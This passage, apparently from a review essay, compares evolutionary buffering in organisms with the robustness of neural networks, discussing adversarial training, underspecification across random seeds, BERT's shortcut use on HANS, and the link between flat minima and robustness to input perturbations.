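Selection for buffering is often so weak that genetic drift outweighs it. Training, by contrast, computes how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights together, so even a slight benefit has some effect. Training should therefore fit the perturbations it uses more closely than selection can.

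Robustness training can also fit a network too closely to its training pictures. Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks (*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, 2021). By the end of training, the network misclassified 10.7% of attacked training pictures but 62.8% of attacked test pictures. Stopping earlier would have lowered the test figure to 54.6%. The attacks had the same type and size in both cases, so the network had over-fitted to the training pictures. The gene networks in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulations also over-fitted, but weaker selection should slow over-fitting.

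Gradient updates can also erase old protection quickly. In the continual-training experiment by Dai and colleagues, a single stage of training on L-infinity attacks removed most of the protection against warping. Organisms, by contrast, can keep unused buffering for thousands of generations if it takes few resources to maintain. Some of their apparent breadth may therefore be protection retained from past conditions rather than better generalisation to new ones.

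### Choosing in advance and responding in a lifetime

A designer can train a network on an attack that nobody has yet launched, and can test it on attacks left out of training to see whether the protection transfers. Evolution has no equivalent of either step. A network's protection is therefore narrow partly because of which attacks the designer chose for training, and the designer can revise that choice before anyone uses the network.

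A network's designer can add information that the training data lack, but a lineage gets information only from how its members survive and reproduce in the conditions they meet. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of a dataset where cars appear in cities and birds in natural settings. A network can label these pictures by either the object or the background, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind will not reveal which it uses. Teney and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions. A designer can supply the missing information, for instance with a few pictures of birds in streets.

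Organisms can respond to perturbations during their lifetimes. A lizard can move into the shade, and a person can learn to recognise objects in fog. Most of the networks in these studies keep their weights fixed during the test, so comparing them with whole organisms makes inherited buffering look broader than it is. A fairer counterpart to a whole organism would be a network together with the people or software that detect new attacks and retrain it.

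The vertebrate immune system shows that selection can also favour a general ability to respond. It shuffles gene segments to make a huge variety of antibodies, some of which bind to molecules that no ancestor ever met. Although each new infection may be unfamiliar, the lineage has faced unfamiliar infections many times.

### Hidden differences between networks

A deployed network is a single set of weights, so it cannot hold cryptic genetic variation as a population with many genotypes can. The closest counterpart is a set of networks that score alike on ordinary tests but behave differently under stress. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return any of many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data.

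They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million pictures. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity, and ObjectNet contains pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

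| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as large on pictures with changed brightness. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

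Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same classes. Some of that increase occurs because ObjectNet pictures are harder, and two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong labels. But the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet also varied more than randomly distributed errors would explain, which was not clearly true on ordinary pictures.

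D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

Language models can diverge much further. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI sentence pairs, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

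McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as following from another if it uses the same words. A model that uses this shortcut will label "the lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On sentences with the subject and object swapped in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and nearly all of the hidden variation was in the sixth, where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer.

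*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. The copies that used the shortcut and those that used grammar lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The random seed in pretraining also matters, since accuracy on HANS examples that contradict the shortcuts varied by nearly 20 percentage points between pretraining seeds in *The MultiBERTs* (2021).

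Hidden differences are sometimes smaller than this. In WILDS, repeated runs on new cameras and laboratory batches differed by much less than the 7-point gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Similarly, a new environment exposes cryptic genetic variation in some traits but not others.

The main difference appears after conditions change. In a population, individuals that do badly leave fewer offspring, and useful variants can spread and combine. Copies of a network don't compete or mate, and a company may deploy only one. The hidden differences then mean only that its behaviour under stress depends partly on luck.

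Designers can make better use of the differences by training several networks and choosing between them later. Teney and colleagues train models together and penalise any overlap in what they respond to:

penalty = cos²( ∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x) )

Here ∇f₁(x) and ∇f₂(x) show how each model's output changes with each pixel of picture x. The penalty is 1 if both models respond to the same pattern of changes, and 0 if the two patterns are at right angles. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural pictures. Without it, the models could differ only in their response to meaningless noise. The designer can then select the best model for a new setting or combine several, but still needs data or knowledge about that setting.

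### Mutations and changes to weights

Congruence links an organism's buffering against mutations to its buffering against environmental changes. The corresponding question for networks is whether robustness to input changes brings robustness to weight changes.

Researchers usually study robustness to weight changes through flatness. A trained network lies in a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and in a sharp one if they raise it quickly. A link with input robustness is plausible because changes to a layer's input and changes to its weights can disturb later layers in similar ways. If a layer computes z = Wx, changing the input by δ adds Wδ to z, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx.

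Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested whether protection spreads from weights to inputs. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for the small change to the weights that most raises the loss, then trains the network to withstand it. The pictures stay unaltered. The table shows percent accuracy, with an L2 attack of size 32/255:

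| Training | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SAM | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| L-infinity adversarial | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| L2 adversarial | 64.2 | 57.5 |

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) never perturbs an input, yet it achieved about 40% of the robustness gain from L2 adversarial training and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that robustness does not arise unless training rewards it.

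Weight perturbations are still an inefficient way to protect against input perturbations. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple classifier with one strong feature and many weak ones, much like the model in Tramèr and Boneh's proof. SAM with weight changes of size ε_SAM and adversarial training with input changes of size ε_AT lead to the same reliance on the strong feature when:

2η / ε_AT ≈ 2 + 3 / ε_SAM²

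Here η is the average size of a weak feature. If η is 0.02, weight changes of size 0.1 have the same effect as input changes of about 0.00013.

Congruence predicts that training against changes to the inputs should also protect against changes to the weights, but adversarial training seems to do the reverse. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) prove that training a simple linear classifier with larger adversarial perturbations leads to a sharper minimum. Random noise has much less effect. The proof assumes that the trained weights minimize the loss on each training example separately, which strictly requires all the examples to lie along a single line. The stronger evidence is that they observed the same trend in experiments with ResNet-18.

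Directly damaging the weights gave a similar result. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set more and more of the weights to zero, as faulty hardware might, in small networks that classify MNIST digits (*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*). Adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained networks averaged 70.4% accuracy on unaltered digits, down from 98.4%. The standard deviation over five runs was 31 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

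Among adversarially trained networks, the two kinds of robustness are correlated. Stutz and colleagues measured how much changes to the weights raised each network's loss under attack. Networks with flatter minima tended to have lower loss under attack, with a correlation of 0.85 for random weight changes and 0.54 for the most harmful ones. This does not conflict with the previous results, because adversarial training may make minima sharper than ordinary training does, while its better versions sharpen them less.

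A flat minimum alone doesn't ensure high robustness, though. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that, in one comparison, a network whose training stopped early had the flattest minimum but not the highest robustness. The gap between its robustness on training and test pictures was small partly because it was less robust on the training pictures.

Data augmentation, the closer match to selection, fits congruence better. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments on CIFAR, AugMix, PixMix and RandAugment gave flatter minima than ordinary training on all three measures. Two other methods, which almost never produced pictures close to the originals, made the minimum sharper on at least one measure. Yoo and Yoon attribute the benefit to altered pictures that stay near the originals, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because PixMix produced far fewer such pictures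 than AugMix and still protected better against corruption.

Even a flat minimum gives only local protection. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive a formula for sharpness in a network's last layer:

sharpness = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²

Here w is the layer's weights, φ the features it receives, and ŷⱼ the probability that the network gives to class j. With two classes, the middle term is 0.48 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01. Sharpness is therefore low wherever the network is confident, even if it is wrong. Walter and colleagues found that attacks often push images into large, flat regions where the wrong label is stable. Matsushita and Raju's simulated gene networks failed similarly, because a large enough shock moved development onto another stable path.
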